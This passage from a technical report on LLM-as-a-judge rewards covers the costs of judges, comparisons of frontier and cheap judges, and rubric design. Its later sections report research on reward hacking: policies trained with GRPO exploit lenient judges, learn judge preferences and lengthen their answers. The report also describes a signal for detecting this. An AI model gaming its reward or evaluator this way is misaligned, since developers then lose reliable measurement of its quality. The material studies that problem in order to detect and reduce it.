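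Evaluation is a small job too. Plesner and colleagues scored each finished medical policy on 140 HealthBench answers. At their rates, grading these with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $19, while grading the roughly 96,000 rollouts from one of their training runs would cost about $12,800. This is why a cheap judge often supplies the rewards and a frontier model measures the result. Rezaei and colleagues, for example, used gpt-4o-mini for training and GPT-5.4 for evaluation.

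Some developers may want to use a frontier model's verdicts during training without paying for one on every case. Li and colleagues had JEV judge every case and sent only the low-confidence cases to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers, this matched or exceeded GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at 41% of its fee, which would cut the medical bill from $12,200 to about $5,000. The saving depends heavily on the task. On two new sets of harder questions, JEV's confidence was low so often that 74% of the cases went to GPT-6 Astra, and the fee fell by only a quarter.

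A developer can also run an open-weight judge on its own hardware. Plesner and colleagues found that Gemma 4 26B graded one HealthBench answer in about half a second on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. Grading 96,000 rollouts would take about 14 processor-hours, while buying the same verdicts from a hosting company would cost about $43. Self-hosting therefore saves money only if the processor costs less than about $3.20 an hour. Avoiding a provider's rate limit may be a larger advantage.

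### Where the savings from falling prices go

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of judging falls at the same rate, then a year later a judge as good as GPT-6 Astra would grade the medical run for about $940. The developer would save this money only if it kept the same quality and amount of judging, instead of paying for a stronger judge or more judging.

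The research projects discussed here mostly used cheaper judges for rewards instead of paying for more capable ones. In 2026, Rezaei and colleagues still trained with gpt-4o-mini, the model Gunjal and colleagues had used a year earlier, although far more capable judges were available. They used a newer frontier model only for evaluation. Plesner and colleagues also used frontier models only for tasks that needed few calls. Companies with larger budgets might pay for more capable judges.

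Developers can spend the savings from lower prices in many ways. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, setting Gemini 3.8 Flash to reason harder roughly doubled its cost, and moving from GPT-5.6 Luna to the next OpenAI model up, GPT-5.6 Terra, multiplied the cost by eight. Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same judge improved accuracy, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes. Five votes cost about five times as much as one, so after a 13-fold fall in prices, a developer could pay for all five and still spend less than half as much as before. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues used a group of different judges as the training reward, which means paying the fees of every judge in the group.

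A developer who always wants the newest frontier judge may save no money. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost about twice as much per judgment as the older GPT-5.6 Sol and was slightly less accurate on their main benchmarks.

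## Does the judge have to be a frontier model?

The judge often does not have to be a frontier model if it only has to compare an answer with a rubric, a source or a reference solution. In several tests from 2026, cheaper judges matched frontier models on this kind of work. Frontier models keep a clear lead where the judge has to work out the right answer itself, as in mathematics, code and logic.

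Most of these tests compare a judge's verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of answers. Raw agreement can mislead when most of the labels are the same, so researchers often report F1 and Cohen's kappa. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of good items the judge accepts, FP the number of bad items it accepts and FN the number of good items it rejects. Cohen's kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which judge and label agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A perfect judge scores 1 on both measures. If 80% of the items are bad, a judge that rejects everything agrees with 80% of the labels but scores 0 on both.

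### Checking citations

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues at PwC tested eight judges on the citations in one long report. They altered about 60% of the report's claims by changing dates, reversing causes or attaching a source on the wrong topic. Each judge then decided, for 624 claims with a cited source, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. One altered claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers the subject, but it does not support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

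The test covered 1,248 decisions. Six language models proposed the labels, and a human reviewer checked every label and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. GPT-5-mini did best on relevance, with an F1 of 0.908 and a kappa of 0.636. Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about 23 times as much per decision, had an F1 of 0.866. Opus had the highest F1 on factual support, at 0.750 against 0.710 for GPT-5-mini. However, the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped, so these scores do not establish which judge is better on factual support.

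GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were also among the six models that proposed the labels, which may have helped them. On the 378 decisions that the human settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, at 0.832, but Opus fell to 0.672 on factual support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.780. The wording of the relevance instructions may also have distorted the ranking, because whether a source provides "supporting information" overlaps with the question of factual support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest F1 on relevance, at 0.700, possibly because it applied that phrase strictly.

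### Equal scores, different rewards

Two judges can have the same F1 even if one makes more false positives and the other more false negatives. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had almost the same F1 on factual support. The counts below follow from the F1 scores and false-negative rates that Leung and colleagues report.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on factual support | 0.671 | 0.649 |
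| Supported claims rejected, out of 115 | 21 | 54 |
| Unsupported claims accepted, out of 509 | about 71 | about 12 |

In training, a judge's errors either withhold reward from good citations (false negatives) or reward bad ones (false positives). GRPO cancels out a judge's general strictness, but not errors that are more common on some kinds of answer than others. For example, the eight judges rejected nearly all the claims that stated the opposite of the truth, but accepted about 14% of those that mixed truth with error or credited the wrong person. A policy trained under a lenient judge could earn reward by writing more of these partly wrong or misattributed claims. Under a judge that rejects nearly half the sound citations, it might learn to cite less or to hedge.

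In a small experiment reported in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train an agent that operates an Android phone, changing only the source of the reward. The trained agent completed 54.6% of a set of easier tasks when the reward came from a program that checked the outcome, 45.4% when it came from GPT-5-mini, and 42.6% when it came from the larger GPT-5.2. GPT-5-mini was also a more accurate judge than GPT-5.2, at 92.2% against 88.8%.

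A Qwen judge was exactly as accurate as GPT-5.2, but the policy trained with it completed only 39.9% of the tasks. Of the attempts that GPT-5.2 accepted, 93.7% were real successes, compared with 80.2% for the Qwen judge. This fits the idea that false positives do more harm than false negatives, but the evidence is weak because it compares each policy at its best point in training. The final versions of the two policies tied on the full set of tasks.

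### Proofs, with and without a reference solution

Mathematical proofs are a harder test because one bad step can invalidate pages of sound argument. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave each judge an Olympiad-style problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, and compared its pass-or-fail decisions with those of expert graders. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on 87.5% of 200 proofs, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5%. GPT-OSS-120B cost $0.0016 per proof, about a hundredth of Opus's $0.162.

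A judge that failed every proof would have reached 71.5% agreement, but the two judges were also close on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, with 0.716 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.680 for Opus. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% agreement came from the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%. Even using that average, the 90% confidence interval excluded the possibility that it trailed Opus by more than five percentage points.

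Grayzel also combined GPT-OSS-120B with two other cheap judges, at a total cost of less than a cent per proof. On the benchmark's full 1,000 proofs, a majority vote accepted 91.2% of the good proofs, but about a quarter of the proofs it accepted were bad. Requiring all three judges to agree reduced the share of bad proofs among those accepted to about one in seven, but accepted only 77.7% of the good proofs. A developer can therefore reduce false positives somewhat by changing the voting rule, without paying for a stronger judge.

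The frontier judges ranked the 200 proofs by quality better than the cheap judges did. Their rank correlation with the experts' grades was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges. Ranking matters for GRPO, which depends on how rollouts compare with each other, but the gap may come from the small sample. On all 1,000 proofs the cheap judges reached 0.70 to 0.74, and Grayzel could not afford to run the frontier models on that many.

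Without a reference solution, smaller models judge proofs less accurately than frontier models. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave six models only the problem and the proof. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also up to 25% less likely to return the same verdict three times in a row.

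Nearly all of the accuracy gap came from the smaller models accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models. Both groups rejected correct proofs at about the same rate. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B identified a crucial justification missing from a proof, made one up and passed the proof. Using such verdicts as a training reward would train a policy to leave gaps in its proofs.

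Better prompts closed much of the gap between the smaller judges and the frontier models. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that targeted such failures, including one that told the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. Their final method made twelve calls per proof, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the calls accepted it. It raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three benchmarks, above the frontier models. The smaller judges evidently had much of the mathematical ability they needed, but did not use it reliably when given a general grading prompt. Making twelve calls per proof would offset part of the saving from using a smaller model.

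### Averaging a smaller judge's scores

Repeated calls also help on ordinary questions. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) used 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge must find the best of four answers. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as an error. With a single call per answer, GPT-5.4 got 71.7% of the items right.

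The same model's scores for the same answer vary from call to call, so the researchers averaged eight scores per answer. This raised GPT-5.4 to 81.5% at five times the cost. They also added one sentence to the prompt for each type of question, such as an instruction to check every step of a mathematical argument. With a single call per answer, this sentence improved the result by three points at almost no extra cost. The two changes together raised GPT-5.4 to 83.6%.

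Smaller models gained more from averaging. With both changes, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8%, the best result in the study, at 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 call per answer. GPT-5.4 mini reached 81.5% at 1.2 times that cost. Most of the improvement from averaging came from the first three scores.

Much of the gain probably came from breaking ties. One call per answer left 20.4% of the items tied, and eight calls left 4.5%. Breaking ties would still be useful in GRPO, which needs differences in score. For this reason, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures how often a judge ties rollouts separately from how accurate it is.

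Lail and Markham also tried sending an answer to the larger model whenever the smaller model's scores varied widely. One version reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, but averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini did better and cost less. They turned off reasoning for every model, so a frontier judge that reasons before scoring might have done better than the ones they tested.

### Judges that write nothing

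Decision models such as JEV cost even less. Rao and Callison-Burch compared JEV and Perplexity's Decider with three low-priced LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They used nine sets of human-labelled decisions, 5,003 in total. Two sets had yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and medical conversations. The other seven mostly used graded scales for material such as learners' essays, chatbot dialogues and answers to everyday questions.

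The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. Each decision model had 27 comparisons, one with each of three LLM judges on each of nine sets. When the LLM judges graded one criterion at a time, JEV was significantly more accurate in four comparisons, significantly less accurate in four, and within five points in another eight. The other 11 were inconclusive. The Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five.

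LLM judges are sometimes inaccurate, so matching one is not always much of an achievement. On the essays, which human raters had graded on five levels, JEV chose the human label 13.4% of the time and the LLM judges between 14.1% and 29.8%. The Decider chose it 47.1% of the time, close to the 51.4% rate at which human raters agreed with each other. On a set of assistant replies, always guessing the same level for each criterion would have been right 60.0% of the time, more often than JEV or any of the three LLM judges.

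JEV is sold by the company TypeSafe, not by either research team. Rao and Callison-Burch work at the University of Pennsylvania. Li and colleagues, who wrote *JEV-as-a-Judge*, work at Carnegie Mellon University. They had funding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and from their university, and free credits from OpenAI, whose models compete with JEV.

Li and colleagues included frontier models in their comparison. JEV ranked eighth of 15 judges on 4,850 judgments from three public benchmarks, 1.7 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Six of the judges show how much the result depends on the task:

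| Judge | RewardBench (ordinary preferences) | HaluEval (support in a given text) | JudgeBench (hard questions of correctness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 89.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 88.4% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| JEV | 92.5% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 87.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 86.1% | 64.0% |

The judges are within about six points of each other on the first two benchmarks and 29 points apart on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to whether a judge can see the verdict by reading the text or has to work it out. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality, safety and whether a response is supported by a given text. It trailed by 7.0 points on expert knowledge, 12.9 on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles.

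Elaborate writing also misled JEV more than GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark that varies the style of answers, JEV trailed by 6.4 points when both answers had the same style and by 13.5 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. This weakness matters more when the judge provides a training reward than in a one-off evaluation, because a policy in training could easily drift towards elaborate answers.

A developer who wants a decision model does not have to depend on TypeSafe. Li and colleagues tested 21 open-weight alternatives and found six whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from JEV's. The Decider, one of the two best, scored 89.0%, compared with 88.3% for JEV.

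### Different judges, the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch found that decision models and LLM judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven sets with graded scales. They had expected the two kinds of judge to err in different places, because only the LLM judges reason before they answer. If the errors were unrelated, a developer could catch one judge's mistakes by asking another.

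The overlap was greatest on JEV's most confident errors. The researchers took the 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets, 84 in all, and checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on them. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. Some repetition is expected, because two judges that are both generally harsh will often give the same low grade. To allow for this, the researchers counted how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label, which predicted a repetition rate of 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the LLM judges repeated the wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with the 47.9% predicted if the errors were independent.

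The next model up from each vendor did not help much, and repeated 94.8% of JEV's confident errors. A panel that took the median verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member.

Some of these apparent errors may be due to the labels. Of JEV's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. Human raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, which any judge that read only the criteria would miss. Another possible cause is shared training data, since the Decider's developers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of Luna, to label some of the Decider's training data.

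Agreement between judges is poor evidence that they are right. A developer can check a cheap judge against a frontier judge to learn whether the cheap one is a good substitute, but needs human labels or known answers to find the mistakes both make.

### When a second opinion is worth paying for

Shared errors also limit cascades, such as the one where JEV passes its uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. A cascade can be more accurate than the expensive judge only if the cheap judge gets some cases right that the expensive one would get wrong. If the two tend to make the same errors, the cascade saves money but adds little accuracy.

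Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades from the recorded verdicts. With the three cheap LLM judges as the fallback, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. That figure is optimistic, because they set the confidence threshold using the same labels on which they scored the cascade. But with JEV first and the LLM judges grading one criterion at a time, a cascade matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets. When the LLM judges read whole rubrics, which is cheaper, a cascade did this on only four.

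Li and colleagues fixed the threshold for their cascade from JEV to GPT-6 Astra before they saw the test results. On the 1,610 test pairs, JEV alone was right 90.9% of the time, GPT-6 Astra alone 92.5%, and the cascade 93.4%. The cascade sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra alone came from the RewardBench pairs. On the JudgeBench pairs, JEV scored 81.3%, the cascade 92.2%, and GPT-6 Astra 93.0%. In a live test on harder pairs, JEV alone scored 76.1%, while the cascade and GPT-6 Astra both scored 90.2%.

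JEV's small lead over GPT-6 Astra may not be real. A researcher who could not see the labels or the judges' verdicts reviewed 29 RewardBench pairs on which the two disagreed, and sided with GPT-6 Astra on 17 and JEV on five. JEV had done better under the benchmark's own labels.

The fallback was much more useful in this study than in the one by Rao and Callison-Burch, probably because the tasks were different and the model was stronger. GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench, where each question has a right answer that a better reasoner can find. Better reasoning won't recover an unwritten convention for grading essays. A frontier judge is therefore most likely to be worth its fee on problems that have a definite answer but no reference answer to consult.

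A cascade still needs a threshold for when to consult the stronger judge. The threshold that worked on one kind of task lost accuracy on another, and Li and colleagues recommend setting it with about 100 human-labelled examples from the developer's own task. On 200 general answers with nothing to check them against, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on hallucination only 53.5% to 56.0% of the time, which is close to guessing, although their average reported confidence was above 90%. Neither a stronger judge nor a cascade would have made the hallucination reward reliable on those answers.

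### Agreement with labels and success in training

All the accuracy figures above come from answers written before anyone trained a policy against the judge. Such training shifts the answers towards those the judge overrates. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics against judges that had no reference answers. The judges accepted a growing share of the answers, while the policies' true accuracy barely changed. Within a model family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

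Training experiments with other tasks still suggest that a mid-sized judge can be enough. In *RANGER* (2026), an agent learned to find information in a network of linked facts. The agent's quality was much lower with an 8-billion-parameter judge than with a 24-billion-parameter one, but barely improved with a 128-billion-parameter one. The smallest judge also gave the most generous scores. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the judge. A 32-billion-parameter judge produced policies about as good as those from a 235-billion-parameter model and from Claude Sonnet. The Sonnet judge favoured longer answers, and the policy trained with it reached the length limit more often.

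These runs did not cover the problems on which the tiers differ most. For much of the mathematics and code in JudgeBench, a developer could use a program as the reward instead of a judge. The harder cases are proofs without a reference solution, expert questions and long records of an agent's work, where programs often cannot grade the answer and cheap judges accept more bad answers than frontier judges do. A developer working on these cases has good reason to test a frontier judge, but would have to train policies with both a cheap judge and a frontier judge to find out whether the extra accuracy produces a better policy.

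## How much control does a developer have over what an outside judge rewards?

A developer can specify exactly what an outside judge should reward, and can rewrite the prompt at any time, but has limited means of making the judge apply the criteria. If the judge fails to apply a criterion or applies it wrongly, the developer can reword the prompt, change a few settings or choose another judge, but cannot examine the judge's weights to find the cause or retrain them to correct it.

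### Stating the criteria

*PReMISE* (2026), a framework for auditing rubrics, starts from the observation that changing the rubric changes what the same judge measures. A reward model fitted to preferences can't be adjusted this way, but some reward models that developers train themselves, such as R3, also take a rubric.

The flexibility is useful only if the rubric is good. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. The model picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the question alone. Some of the drop may come from ties, which occur when both answers meet the same criteria.

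The researchers, who work at Meta, blame rubrics that miss aspects of quality, count the same aspect several times or favour the worse answer. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and eight sample answers, and writes a first rubric.
2. If more than two of the sample answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that many answers meet does little to separate them.
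3. One filter removes criteria that favour answers from Llama 3 8B, a small model, over answers from GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. A formula sets the weights so that groups of related criteria do not dominate the score.

The formula makes the weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and 1 is a column of ones. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, two of them correlate at 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The two correlated criteria then get weights of 0.30 each, and the third gets 0.40.

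Correlation also limits what extra criteria can add. In the bound on judging errors that Shen and colleagues derive, m equally informative criteria whose errors have a correlation of ρ count as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, seven criteria count as 1.75 and twenty as only 1.9. The method expanded the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20, which would have achieved little if the new criteria had mostly repeated the old ones.

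On JudgeBench, GPT-4o's accuracy depended on the rubric as follows:

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% |
| Written from the question and sample answers | 66.8% |
| Full method, equal weights | 70.0% |
| Full method, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% |

The full method scored 17.7 points higher than using no rubric, but showing the rubric writer some sample answers alone accounted for 11.2 of those points. Half of the sample answers came from GPT-4o and half from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, the full method's accuracy fell to 62.3%. JudgeBench questions have right answers, so a good answer from another strong model probably served as a rough reference.

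The better rubrics also helped in training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, they raised the score of a small policy, Qwen3-4B, from 77.9% to 82.8% on BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended writing and reasoning. Rubrics written in one pass from sample answers raised the score to 79.2%.

The filter in step 3 takes some control away from the developer because it is based on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be wrong where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and recommend turning the filter off in such cases or replacing it with a broader check.

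### Getting the judge to follow them

The effect of a good rubric still depends on how the judge interprets it. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, within a rubric, judges came closest to human raters where the grade description referred to something visible in the text. A developer therefore has more control with a description such as "names five artefacts" than with "shows good judgement".

Even when a judge has scored every criterion, its overall verdict may not follow from those scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the extent to which it does schematic adherence. They had four judges compare chatbots' answers to 500 hard questions with those of a baseline model. In a single response, the judge scored the comparison from 1 to 5 on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict on the same scale. The researchers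 then fitted this equation to each judge's scores:

overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + error

Schematic adherence is R², the share of the variation in overall scores that the equation explains. The researchers also tried a more flexible equation, with squares and products of the scores, and kept whichever fitted better. The rest of the variation is unexplained:

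| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

Some of the unexplained variation comes from judges following the prompt, which asked them to consider how much each criterion should matter in the domain at hand. A judge that sensibly gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in fiction would leave variation unexplained. The judges are also small or old by the standards of 2026. Still, the figures show that a judge's overall verdict can follow its own scores only loosely.

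Feuer and colleagues also found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. When scores are this closely correlated, doubling the weight on conciseness hardly changes the ranking. Adding up separate verdicts in code makes the total follow the criteria, but it doesn't make the verdicts more distinct. Results from Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it may also reduce quality somewhat.

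Many rubrics also have no rule for conflicts between criteria. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, made 200 pairs of short answers in which each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion. They showed each pair in both orders to GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI. When the rubric had no such rule, the judge picked a winner in 176 of 400 trials. In 119 of those, it did not state the trade-off its choice depended on.

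A second prompt told the judge to declare a winner only if one answer was better on some criterion and worse on none. GPT-6.1 Sol then never declared a winner in these conflicts. The required answer format also changed, so the rule may not be the only cause, but the result suggests that a strong judge will follow a developer's rule for conflicts. In training, the rule would have to pick a winner, for instance by weighting the criteria, because tied rollouts produce no signal.

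A developer who sets the rule for combining a judge's scores does not control the scores. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chatbot answers on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. For example, one answer might be more helpful and the other more truthful. Under the same rule, GPT-6.1 Sol declared a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials. It applied the rule correctly every time, but in those 16 trials its own scores for the criteria showed no conflict.

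People disagree about criteria too. In the same study, the researchers applied the rule to human raters' scores and compared the result with each rater's overall preference. The two conflicted in 0.6% of cases when the rule used the rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average of three other raters' scores. A developer therefore has to decide whose reading of a criterion the judge should follow, and check the judge against labels from those people.

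The rubric's wording may also affect verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubrics from HealthBench and a benchmark of research reports, found that rubric text alone helped predict judges' verdicts. This does not prove that judges ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

### Judges that favour their own students

A judge can also reward answers that resemble its own writing, even though no rubric mentions this resemblance. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on text that the judges wrote. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers, giving each large model its own "students". The large models then judged the students against each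 other.

The preference leakage score compares two judges. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this percentage and the equivalent one for Gemini's student. Averaged over two benchmarks, the scores were:

| Pair of judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
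|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the high scores involve Gemini, so the effect is not universal. The score also measures only how much two judges disagree, so it cannot show which one is wrong. A separate test with human labels gives better evidence of bias. In each pair, one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 was 17.8 points more likely to wrongly prefer that model's answer than to wrongly reject it.

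Changing GPT-4's prompt did not reduce this bias, which was 18.3 points afterwards. Correcting the model's scores using a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points. A developer can make such a correction without access to the judge's weights.

Leakage was weaker when the judge was only related to the teacher than when both were the same model. With the Mistral students, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were from an older series. It was also only 5.2% when the large models chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices. This test is the closest to reward modelling, and it suggests that labels transmit less of a judge's style than full answers do. But the students trained on one fixed set of choices, and a policy that trains against a live judge has many more chances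 to learn that judge's preferences. A developer should therefore evaluate the policy with an unrelated judge, so that a closer match to the training judge's preferences isn't counted as progress.

### Training against the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran such a check throughout training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and GPT-OSS-120B judged another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers but did not influence training.

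Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

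| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Leniency alone would not produce this pattern because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant and so cannot make two curves diverge. In the medical domain, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in the exploitation rate.

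HealthBench scores confirmed that the policy had lost quality. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing a quarter of its earlier gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 31.6% at the last checkpoint.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 and a smaller model to classify 53,447 criteria that, according to the panel, the training judges had wrongly credited. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unstated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors as GPT-4o-mini, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions.

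The judge's most common error was to mark a criterion as met when the answer met only part of it. The grading prompt contained a clear instruction to require every part, except in lists of examples. The developer can do more to prevent this error by rewriting the rubric than by repeating the instruction, since splitting a two-part criterion into two lets the judge grade each part separately.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers. On a measure that averages F1 over passes and fails, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as closely as the panel did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points lower than GPT-OSS-120B, yet the policies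 trained against it went much further wrong. Each setting had only one training run, but the result suggests that accuracy on fixed answers is not enough to choose a training judge.

### A warning signal from the policy itself

Running a panel of three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities, which the developer can always read. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and generate ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

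gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)], per token

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy is learning to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its reward did not show that the policy had stopped improving.

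A developer can use this signal to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which criteria the policy is exploiting. The signal also treats the rubric as the target, so it cannot detect what the rubric leaves out.

Such omissions mattered even with the stronger training judge. When the panel used the rubric to compare the trained medical policy with the original model, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

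This probably happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted material. The trained policy wrote answers 2.8 times as long as before. The comparison without a rubric was not neutral, because judges were instructed to score conciseness and pay special attention to false claims. The same policy improved on HealthBench, so how bad the trade-off was depends on how much a reader values completeness, but the developer had not chosen it deliberately.

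### Updating the rubric during training

Developers could update the rubric as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this, called OnlineRubrics. For each prompt, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric, and GPT-4.1-mini uses the longer rubric to calculate the reward.

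This can catch habits that nobody foresaw, such as answers that include claims about their own relevance. OnlineRubrics raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, to 55.0%, from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no part in training, also scored the policy slightly higher on held-out human rubrics, at 63.2% against 61.0%.

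Training with OnlineRubrics raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 30.0% to 55.0%, but only from 28.2% to 30.4% after the benchmark's correction for length. Updating the rubric therefore did not stop the policy from winning by writing longer answers.

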